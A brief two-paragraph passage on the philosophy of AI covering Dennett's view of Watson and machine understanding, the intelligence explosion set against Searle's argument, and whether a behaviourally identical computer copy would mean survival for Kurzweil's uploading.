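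The philosopher Daniel Dennett, writing on Edge, thought that if Watson diagnoses patients better than doctors do, it does not matter whether it can think. He was more worried that people would credit such machines with understanding and trust them with tasks they were never built for. He uses "understanding" in a practical sense that developers can test, in which a system that understands medicine can cope with a case unlike any it has seen.

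Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines design better machines, so it could happen even if Searle is right. Consciousness matters much more to Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with their machines and live on in them. If a computer copy behaved exactly like the person but experienced nothing, the person would not have survived, even if the copy convinced everyone who knew them.
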